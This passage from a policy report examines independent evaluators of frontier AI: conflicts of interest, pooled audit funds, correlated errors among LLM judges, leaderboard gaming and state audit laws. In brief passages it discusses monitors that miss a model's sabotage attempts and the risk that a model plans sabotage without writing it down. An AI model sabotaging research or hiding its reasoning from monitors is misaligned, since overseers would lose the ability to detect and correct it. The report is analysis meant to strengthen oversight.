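But a shortage of staff will probably keep the number of organizations that test frontier models growing, even if readers continue to wait for METR's verdict. Apollo needs six people for four months, or two person-years, to study one subject at one developer. Doing the same at five developers would take ten person-years each time, and evaluators would have to repeat the work as models changed. METR is unlikely to have enough staff to do all of this on top of its reviews and monitoring tests.

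## How payment, access and careers can compromise an evaluator

METR and Transluce, two of the best-known frontier evaluators, don't charge developers for evaluations, so a developer can't threaten to stop paying them. But developers can still influence evaluators, because they decide who gets access next time, they hire from the same small group of researchers, and some of their employees donate to evaluators. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly shown that any of this had changed a frontier evaluator's conclusion, though auditors in other industries have slanted their reports under similar pressures.

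### Telling capture from honest mistakes

Suppose an unpaid evaluator spends six weeks at an AI developer. Its draft report warns that the developer's monitoring software would miss most attempts by a model to sabotage research. The evaluator's director worries that the developer won't allow another assessment next year, so the published version says only that the software "has room for improvement". The director makes this change even though nobody has offered money or made a threat.

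This is capture, even though no money changed hands, because readers got a weaker warning than the evaluator thought they needed. The director may believe that staying on good terms with the developer will do more good in the long run, and may be right. But the people relying on the report couldn't know that the director had weakened the warning for that reason.

The same mild sentence could also have an innocent explanation. The developer's engineers might have shown the evaluator a second monitor that catches most of the attempts, which would be a good reason to change the draft. The evaluator might have misread the logs, or lacked the skill to attack the monitor properly. A reader who sees only the final report can't tell which of these happened.

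A lenient record across many reports can suggest capture but doesn't prove it, because an unskilled evaluator will also miss more problems than it invents. A better test is whether the same evaluator reports differently when the company under review no longer chooses and pays it. Researchers have run that test on pollution auditors in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

The state of Gujarat requires many factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. About half of them kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams also repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants,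 and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Where plants chose their own auditors, the reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of the typical spread between plants (0.21 standard deviations), and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

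Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned them to. This is strong evidence of capture, since incompetent auditors would have made similar mistakes at both groups of plants.

The experiment doesn't show clearly which change mattered most, because random assignment, central payment and re-checks all began at the same time. The fixed fee was also higher than plants had typically paid, so auditors could better afford to do the work. Random assignment might achieve much less if nobody repeated the measurements.

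### What carries over to a market with few clients

Random assignment makes a client's goodwill less valuable to an evaluator, because a developer that can't choose its evaluator can't reward a lenient one with more work. This could hold even with five frontier developers and two evaluators. But an evaluator assigned by coin toss would return to the same developer every other year on average and need help from the same engineers each time, so it would still have some reason to avoid annoying them.

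Random assignment also requires auditors who can replace one another. Any qualified auditor in Gujarat could measure smoke from a chimney, but only one or two organizations may be able to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Re-checking an AI audit would also be harder than re-checking a pollution reading, which is a number that inspectors can compare with a legal limit. Two honest and competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model would sabotage its developer. A second team could still rerun the first team's tests or read a random sample of the same transcripts, which would at least catch an evaluator that had ignored clear evidence.

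The effect on honesty is more likely to carry over to AI audits than the effect on pollution. Gujarat's regulator could act on a truthful report by penalizing a plant or shutting it down, whereas a frontier developer that gets a bad report mostly faces bad publicity.

### The price of being invited back

Even an evaluator that charges nothing needs access that only the developer can give. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes evaluators as subordinates of the developers whose models they need to use. It argues that the relationship stays friendly only until an evaluation result calls for action the developer doesn't want to take.

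METR's experience is the best evidence against this view. In May, METR (2026) publicly judged Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate, partly because of the coarse questions and framing in Anthropic's staff survey. Five months later, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR employee-like access. METR also says it had more editorial independence in its study of rogue deployments at four developers than in earlier evaluations.

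METR may be a special case, however, because it is the most visible evaluator. A developer could stop inviting a less famous one without attracting as much attention. METR's criticism in May also did not dispute Anthropic's conclusion, so it was less damaging to the company than a finding of high risk would have been. It is still unclear how a developer would treat an embedded evaluator that told it to stop training a model.

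Transluce may face this pressure soon, because it will probably be writing its first report while OpenAI decides how much access to offer for the next assessment. Transluce's right to disclose which requests OpenAI refused should make it harder for OpenAI to apply pressure quietly. Signing a contract for several assessments upfront would also help, although the evaluator would face the same pressure when the contract was about to end.

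Free computing creates a similar dependence. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free tokens from them. In an earlier statement, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder Elizabeth Barnes says that several developers provided free access for research even when METR wasn't evaluating their models.

This could matter more as automation shifts the cost of testing from staff to computing. Suppose an evaluator makes 200 attempts at long tasks, each using 2 billion tokens. At a hypothetical $1 per million tokens, the tests would cost $400,000. METR, with about $71 million in recent commitments, could pay this itself. An evaluator with a $2 million budget would have to spend a fifth of it.

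Control over publication can affect an evaluator more subtly. Both Anthropic and OpenAI can remove confidential information from evaluators' reports. A conclusion looks weak when the evidence for it is missing, so an evaluator might soften the conclusion to match the evidence it can show, even if the company hasn't influenced its judgment. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR included a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The table let readers see that METR had more evidence than it could publish, but they still had to trust METR's interpretation of the unpublished evidence.

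### The evaluators' own rules

Evaluators have created rules to address some of these pressures. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, publishes a standard called AEF-1, which METR helped develop. The standard requires that the company under review have no organizational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must also publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose conflicts relevant to each evaluation. A checklist covers particular conflicts, such as staff who also work for the developer.

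On September 18, 2026, the Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks every frontier developer to do five things:

- use independent evaluators that control their own reports and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings
- bring in several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree
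- allow evaluators to publish their methods, findings and terms of access
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, with funding that would continue after an unflattering report
- give them the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors.

Under the independence condition, evaluators should also have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Anthropic announced its evaluation partnership with Accenture on the day the letter appeared. Accenture was already helping Anthropic sell its products, so the arrangement seems to break this condition unless that business is too small to count as significant.

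The letter is more permissive about redactions. Developers could remove material to protect intellectual property, security, privacy or public safety, as long as the process had a time limit. These terms would probably allow Anthropic's removal of details that might help its competitors.

Some signatories lead evaluation organizations that would benefit from better access and secure funding. Many others are academics with less to gain, and the conditions are sensible whoever proposed them. But neither the letter nor AEF-1 can force a developer to accept an evaluator it doesn't like.

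### Jobs on the other side

AEF-1's checklist asks whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that this question misses an evaluator who left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it, or is considering a job offer from it. Scientific journals often ask about a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

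Bak-Coleman, a researcher who criticizes the Forum's claims to independence, gives two examples. One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer on the checklist was "No". Another METR researcher contributed to a report that covered OpenAI soon after leaving the company, and the report's checklist didn't mention this.

METR disclosed the job talks in the same assessment that Bak-Coleman cites. AEF-1 also has a general rule that relevant conflicts must be disclosed, which should cover a pending job offer even though there is no specific question about one. Bak-Coleman's criticism of the checklist is still right, because people are more likely to forget a conflict when nobody asks about it. Adding questions about the past few years and about job talks would be easy.

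Evidence from credit ratings suggests that the prospect of a job can affect an evaluator's judgment. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examines analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers, but not of the other companies they rated. An AI evaluator's hope of impressing a developer with a sharp critique would be a weak safeguard against this bias.

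Evaluators can make jobs at AI companies less tempting to their staff by paying well. METR says its base salaries are competitive with those at top AI companies, though as a nonprofit it can't offer shares that may soon be worth much more. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

Many of the people who understand how frontier models are trained learned it at a frontier developer, so a long waiting period, such as a four-year ban, would exclude some of the best evaluators. By the time they could start work, much of what they knew would be out of date. Bak-Coleman cites a compromise from medicine. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a panelist with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, an evaluator in job talks with Anthropic could explain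 how its systems work but have no say in the conclusion.

### Donors with a stake in developers

Evaluators that refuse fees need donors, and some of those donors made their money from AI. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing directly from AI developers, and it had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy in November 2026.

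If one company had provided 32% of an auditor's income, that share would be far above the 10% or 15% that raises concern in many industries. Individual donors are different, because they don't decide together and some may want Transluce to find their employer's mistakes. Still, an evaluator could reasonably fear losing several of them after a harsh report on Anthropic. Transluce could reduce that worry by disclosing how many people gave the money, since 50 small donors would have less influence than one large one.

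The combined 38% probably understates how much of Transluce's money depends on the two companies' success. Under its policy, Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic with valuable shares and donated a week later wouldn't be counted.

To guard against conflicts of interest, Transluce refuses money that would give a donor editorial control, owns no shares in AI developers, and bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. It also says it will disclose relevant funding alongside its findings.

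METR is stricter about donors. It can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. The ban doesn't mention outside investors or former employees, so a donor could still own shares in a company that METR reviews. Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1 for not requiring evaluators to disclose such stakes.

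In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a broader charge about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats the risks of advanced AI as a priority. He argues that a small group of wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move among all three. He asks whether anyone would trust an environmental inspector with similar ties to BP and Shell.

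Members of the movement have made a similar argument. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how concern about AI led people to join companies such as Anthropic, where some became rich. They then donated to organizations with similar ideas, including some that evaluate their employers. This can be a problem even if nobody planned it. Transluce's figures show that at least some of this money is flowing, but not how many of the donors consider themselves effective altruists.

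There is also independent evidence that evaluators share funders. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funded the evaluations in its sample more often than chance would explain. If one of those funders lost interest or ran short of money, several evaluators could lose funding at the same time.

Evaluators can answer that many of them chose this work because they share the concern about AI, and that donors worried about AI have little reason to pay for false reassurance. The comparison with oil companies is therefore imperfect. A donor who owns Anthropic shares may profit when the company looks safe, but could also believe that its products might cause a disaster. These interests conflict, and METR's critical reviews suggest that the financial one doesn't always prevail.

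Bak-Coleman worries that evaluators are too close to AI companies, but some critics have the opposite worry, that evaluators exaggerate the danger of AI. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, expects opponents of AI regulation to make this case by pointing out that people who campaign for mandatory evaluations have financial and personal ties to organizations that would get the work. Both criticisms could be partly right, since an evaluator could overstate the risks of AI in general and still be lenient toward the developer it trusts most.

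Bak-Coleman's best point is that independence also depends on how an evaluator looks to outsiders. He quotes METR's own policy, where the test is whether a reasonable person who knew all the details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many people outside the movement probably would, even if every evaluator had been honest. METR could use funders and reviewers from outside the movement to check some of its work, which would help even if the checks found no problems.

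Leicht proposes that evaluators become ordinary businesses, less driven by a mission, that work for governments and civil society groups. That would loosen their ties to the movement but make them more dependent on fees, and civil society groups have much less money than developers. If developers became their main customers, the evaluators would be in the same position as Gujarat's old auditors.

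### Buying the evaluator

A developer can also try to buy an evaluator. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Goodfire. The companies discussed a partnership as well as an acquisition, and Goodfire became an embedded assessor after reportedly declining to sell.

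The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted Goodfire's technology and staff, and there is no evidence that it wanted to buy a favorable report. But a possible sale could affect an evaluator's judgment even if the buyer has no such intention. If publishing a harsh finding lowered the chance of a $5 billion sale by one percentage point, the evaluator's owners would lose $50 million on average, which is more than most evaluation contracts are worth.

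Goodfire also has a tie to OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, which invested in it in April 2025, as Bak-Coleman points out. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, but its rule against control covers only the company under review. In theory, a competitor of that company could control the evaluator, which might then be too harsh instead of too lenient. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

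METR and Transluce are nonprofits, so they have no shareholders who could profit from a sale. But a developer could still hire their best staff, which might do almost as much damage as an acquisition and would not have to be announced.

### Paying from a common pool

A pooled fund would weaken several of these channels because developers would pay into it, but somebody else would choose and pay the evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* explains that many assessors are small and can easily become too dependent on a single AI company's contracts. The fund could replace those contracts and some of the donations that now make people suspicious.

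The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign auditors their work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mandatory fund instead. Chowdhury runs Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that might compete for such work, though the paper says evaluators should have no role in running the fund.

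| | Must companies take part? | Who assigns the reviewer? | Who checks the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Yes | Researchers, at random | Independent teams that repeat measurements |
| Federation of American Scientists | No | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, with government oversight |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Yes | A committee of the fund | A separate oversight body |

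The fund that Kalkar and colleagues describe would charge companies according to the work their systems required. Evaluators would submit detailed plans. A committee would first judge their expertise and security, then compare prices only among the proposals that were good enough. If several qualified, the committee would rotate the work or hold a competition. A company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the necessary skills, but it couldn't choose a replacement.

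The fund would pay evaluators at agreed milestones, such as when they delivered their evidence. Their pay couldn't depend on a favorable result or increase with the number of failures they found, which might tempt them to report trivial ones. The fund would set money aside to repeat evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto the repeats. These are the closest equivalent to Gujarat's re-checks. Another part of the budget would help new evaluators, since choosing only those with the best records would keep the work with a few established evaluators.

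### Who would control the pool

An opt-in pool would struggle to resist pressure from the companies that paid for it. If five frontier developers contributed equally, each would provide 20% of the money. A developer that disliked its evaluator could threaten to leave, and the clearinghouse would be tempted to give in, as an auditor with one very large client would be. A pool run by the developers' own Frontier Model Forum could start sooner because it wouldn't need a new law, but the companies under review would help control it.

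A trust can protect money that companies have already handed over. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years, so it couldn't take the money back after an unwelcome decision. But the board relies on Meta to add more money, and Meta could refuse. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law requiring companies to pay in advance.

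Even mandatory fees don't remove all of the payers' influence. The paper models its fund largely on the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, which collects mandatory fees from public companies under the SEC's oversight. It also draws on the system in which drug companies pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) reviews of their products. The FDA decides whether to approve the products, but also negotiates the fee program with the industry every five years. An AI fund would be safer if an outside body set the fees and developers could only comment on them.

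Government control would bring a different danger, because officials might push a body they oversee to go easy on a company they favor or to be hard on one that has criticized them. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan influence, yet its proposed clearinghouse would be under direct government oversight. Kalkar and colleagues say a nongovernmental body could oversee the evaluators. They also want a public body to approve the fund's budget and outside accountants to audit its books every year.

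A single fund could also become the only important customer for frontier evaluations. An evaluator that offends one of five developers today can still work for the other four, but if it offended the fund's administrator, it might lose all its work. Fixed rules for assigning work and an appeals process would reduce that risk. Evaluators could also keep some donor funding so they could afford to publish a finding the administrator disliked.

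## What happens when evaluators share tests, tools and assumptions

Evaluators that run the same tests, score answers with similar models or expect the same kinds of failure are more likely to miss the same dangers, even if each evaluator is honest, well funded and free to publish. Researchers call this uniformity monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Language models from competing companies make many of the same mistakes, so evaluators that automate their scoring are probably less independent of one another than they look.

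### Many firms, one test

Suppose three equal-sized firms audit hospital chatbots, each with its own methods. This market is very concentrated, with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 3 × 33.3², or about 3,333. In another market, thirty equal-sized firms all run the same automated suite, and the HHI is only about 333. Now suppose a chatbot has a dangerous flaw that any one firm has a 20% chance of missing.

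| Market | HHI | Chance that one firm misses the flaw | Chance that every firm misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms, independent methods | 3,333 | 20% | 0.8% |
| Thirty firms, one suite | 333 | 20% | 20% |

The second market looks ten times more competitive, but it is 25 times more likely to miss the flaw altogether.

A vendor that hires only one auditor has the same 20% risk of a missed flaw whether audit firms share one test suite or use three independent methods. Independent methods help when many systems have the same flaw. For example, 300 hospitals might use chatbots built on one faulty model, with every firm auditing some of them. If the firms share one suite, there is a 20% chance that none of them finds the flaw. With three independent methods, that chance is 0.8%, and a firm that finds the flaw can warn everyone else. Shared tests are therefore most dangerous for problems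 that start in a frontier model and spread to the products built on it.

Real evaluators would probably share some of their methods. Suppose five of them each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw. If they work independently, all five miss it 0.2⁵ of the time, or 0.032%. If half the time they effectively share one result, perhaps because they used the same scoring model, the chance is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.1002

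or about 10%, which is more than 300 times higher. Hiring 45 more evaluators who shared results in the same way would leave it at 10%.

### How a better tool can make the group worse

A common test suite can make each evaluator better at finding flaws but the group worse. If each evaluator's own method misses 20% of flaws and the suite misses only 10%, each has a good reason to switch. But three evaluators using independent methods would all miss only 0.8% of flaws, while three using the suite would all miss the same 10%.

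Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved a related result about hiring. In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

The proof needs two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. This makes an independent ranking valuable, because a firm that hires later can often get its own first choice instead of the algorithm's second choice. The other is that the firm that hires later does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

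Under these conditions, whatever the accuracy of the human evaluators, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though they would hire better people overall without it. This loss can occur without any unusual event, because each firm considers its own gain and ignores the good candidates it takes from the other.

Later work is more reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) measures the loss in a closely related model and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad". *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that outcomes can improve drastically when firms respond strategically to the algorithm instead of following its recommendations. An evaluator could similarly assume that its competitors have run the common suite and spend its own time on what the suite leaves out.

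That reassurance only partly applies to safety testing. These papers measure the overall quality of the people hired, so one slightly worse choice makes little difference. When five evaluators look for a rare but disastrous flaw, the search succeeds if at least one of them finds it.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for models having the same developer.

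A model that marks answers without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that scoring models therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those made by the same company as the scoring model.

Using another company's model as the scorer doesn't fully solve this problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models were after allowing for chance:

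similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 91%, that is 9 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

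Goel and colleagues found that all nine scoring models in their study gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. The researchers also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They caution that this is a correlation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also making it worse.

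Two studies from 2026 estimate how much a panel of scoring models is worth. Both use a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the number of scorers and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. In the example with five evaluators, *r* is 0.5, so the five are worth about 1.7 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested several panels, including one of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

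| Panel | Scorers | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Kohli's nine models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Majority voting was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. These results probably overstate the problem somewhat. The models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings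 of ambiguous sentences. Several of the models are also old.

Hossain and colleagues' results are more worrying because they cover newer models. GPT, Claude and Grok each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent scorers would. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain this, because adjusting for it left the correlation between frontier models almost unchanged.

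An auditor who counts every model's vote as separate evidence can also find a difference between two systems that doesn't exist. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, this mistake made one system look significantly better than another, even though a test that allowed for shared errors found no significant difference.

Evaluators may make some of the same mistakes because they follow the same instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that they made mistakes in many of the same places. One possible reason is that the writers of the grading instructions relied on unstated conventions. If a hospital's instructions don't say that a child's dose depends on weight, two scorers with nothing else in common might both accept the adult dose.

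### Tuning a model to a popular test

When evaluators share a test, developers can also tailor their models to that one test, much as banks used free rating software to design securities that would pass. The best-documented case in AI is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these comparisons and found that a few developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

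Choosing the best of 27 scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If each score has a standard error of about 10 points, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. Developers can have good reasons to test several versions, but readers need to know how many they tested.

Large developers also got more data to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, though this doesn't prove that the model improved at anything beyond appealing to this kind of voter.

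Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about how often its models appeared. They disclosed this, and submitted private versions themselves to measure the advantage. The study covers events up to April 2025, so it may not reflect how Arena works now. It mainly proposed banning developers from withdrawing scores and limiting the number of private versions.

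### What hiding the tests might do

Secret questions should be harder to train for. Dave and colleagues simulated this with six developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 customer groups over 40 monthly rounds. Language models played the developers' strategy teams, a regulator and the funders. Each developer had strengths and weaknesses in six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. The simulation measured the gap between each developer's benchmark scores and its customers' satisfaction.

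Fully private tests narrowed this gap on ten benchmarks compared with fully public ones, but widened it on three: instruction following, legal reasoning and clinical reasoning. The clinical result is the most relevant to the hospital. The public clinical test mainly rewarded knowledge, while the private version gave more credit for reasoning, where the simulated developers were stronger.

A hypothetical model scores 50 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning. If knowledge counts for 65% of the public test and reasoning for 35%, the model's overall score is 60.5. If each counts for half of the private test, its score is 65. The private score is higher only because the weights differ, and the model is no better for patients.

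The simulation is limited evidence about the effects of secrecy because Dave and colleagues represented private testing largely by changing how much each ability counted. When they kept those weights the same and changed only what the evaluator published, no benchmark's gap widened or narrowed consistently. They also didn't check whether real private tests weight abilities differently from public ones. With a different starting set of benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the fixed-rule version of the simulation. A modest practical lesson is that evaluators who write private tests should check that they measure the same thing as the public ones.

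### Shared backgrounds and ideas about risk

Evaluators can use different software and still overlook the same danger because they have similar ideas about what might go wrong. Bak-Coleman criticizes staff moves as a threat to independence, and they could also give honest people the same blind spots. One METR board member, for example, was previously a founding advisor at Transluce. The head of Guidelight, which belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, had worked at OpenAI and at a charity associated with effective altruism.

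This doesn't show that the evaluators think alike. Their methods range from studying a model's internal activity to attacking the software that monitors it, and people in this small community often disagree in public. But several frontier evaluators look for misbehavior partly by reading a model's written reasoning, so they may share the assumption that a model planning sabotage would write the plan down. If a model could plan sabotage without doing so, they might all miss it. Apollo's project at OpenAI is valuable because it will examine part of this question.

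Evaluators' choice of which risks to test may matter even more. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most consequential ways that risks arise and "neglect the AI harms that most impact people". It cites New York's hiring law as an example of too narrow a scope. Auditors under that law could all calculate the required ratios correctly without checking whether the tool chose suitable people.

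Kalkar and colleagues similarly complain that proposals for independent verification focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models. A model could pass tests for biological weapons and sabotage and still give confused patients bad advice about their medicines. The focus is reasonable for evaluators with few staff, because a catastrophe would be much worse than any one hospital's mistakes. It becomes a problem if a hospital takes the evaluators' approval to mean that every risk has been checked.

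Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers, not evaluators, to decide which systems and risks need independent review. This would make the choice more accountable but could also make it more uniform, because evaluators would have little commercial reason to look for risks the law didn't list.

### Why evaluators still need common tests

If every evaluator wrote its own tests, buyers would struggle to compare the results. A chatbot that gives dangerous answers to 0.7% of one auditor's questions may be no safer than one that does so on 1.2% of another's, because the second set may be harder. Using the same questions for both removes that uncertainty. Princeton CITP, a university technology policy center, reports that experts at a Stanford-MIT-Princeton workshop called for standardized evaluation practices but also valued the diverse perspectives of outside evaluators.

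A common test also makes it easier for a second firm to repeat the first one's work and catch its mistakes. Repeating the test can't show that the questions left out an important drug, but outsiders can look for such gaps if the test is public.

If thirty firms each spent $500,000 writing their own suite of medical questions, the total would be $15 million, and many of the questions would be nearly identical. Sharing one suite would save $14.5 million, which could pay for many interviews with nurses.

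### Keeping some of both

Thirty firms could share three independently written test suites instead of using thirty, at a total cost of $1.5 million. Testing a chatbot with all three would reduce the risk of a complete miss from 20% to 0.8%. This calculation assumes that the suites have different weaknesses, which may not be true if the three teams used the same model to draft their questions.

The most practical arrangement is probably for evaluators to share a core test suite and each add private tests. Suppose the core suite misses a flaw 20% of the time, and five evaluators each add private tests that independently catch half of what the core misses. The chance that all five miss the flaw falls to 0.2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.6%. If all five bought the same private tests, it would be 10%. Even mediocre private tests are therefore worth having if they differ from one evaluator to the next.

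Rotating the people who write the tests would stop developers from learning one team's habits. A regulator or industry body could have a different team replace a third of the common questions each year, while keeping enough old ones to compare results over time. This would also create work for newcomers. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* proposes criteria for deciding who should write an evaluation, and recommends public tools, accreditation and help connecting outside evaluators with AI companies. But rotation will do little if the new authors come from the same few organizations as the old ones.

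Scoring models from different companies can still make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors with each other as three Google models did, but far fewer with small open models. Adding five of these weaker models to a panel of six frontier models doubled its effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. An auditor might therefore use the best models to assign the scores and send a pharmacist the answers on which the weaker ones disagree.

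People also need to check answers on which all the models agree. Suppose the models pass 1,986 of the chatbot's 2,000 answers, but ten of those are dangerous. A pharmacist who reads 200 of the passed answers at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one dangerous answer. One would be enough to show that the models share a weakness, and the pharmacist could then look for similar cases.

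Evaluators would help readers most by publishing where they disagree, ideally with a list of what each found before they shared results. Ecologists estimate animal populations by counting how many animals appear in both of two separate samples, and the same method can estimate how many flaws remain unfound. If one evaluator finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Together they have found 16, so about four probably remain.

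If the evaluators had used similar tests, they might have had 9 flaws in common. The estimated total would then be 13.3, and because they would have found 13 between them, the search would look almost complete. Readers can tell whether such a large overlap reflects a nearly complete search or similar testing only if the evaluators also publish which tests, scoring models and instructions they shared.

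## How audit laws and licensing change who can enter the market

In 2026, three American states passed laws that will shape the market for AI audits. Illinois will require the largest developers to buy an audit every year from 2028. California will restrict who can sell some kinds of audit, and Connecticut will let companies use a successful check as evidence in lawsuits against them. In all three states, the company under review chooses its auditor. The laws will probably bring accounting firms into frontier auditing, but they do little to stop a company from seeking out a lenient auditor.

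### Illinois creates compulsory customers

Illinois enacted its AI safety law in July 2026. It resembles laws in California and New York, but according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), only Illinois requires an independent audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The company must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it handles ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, protection against theft of its models, and risks from using them internally. The auditor checks whether the company has met these requirements and followed its framework.

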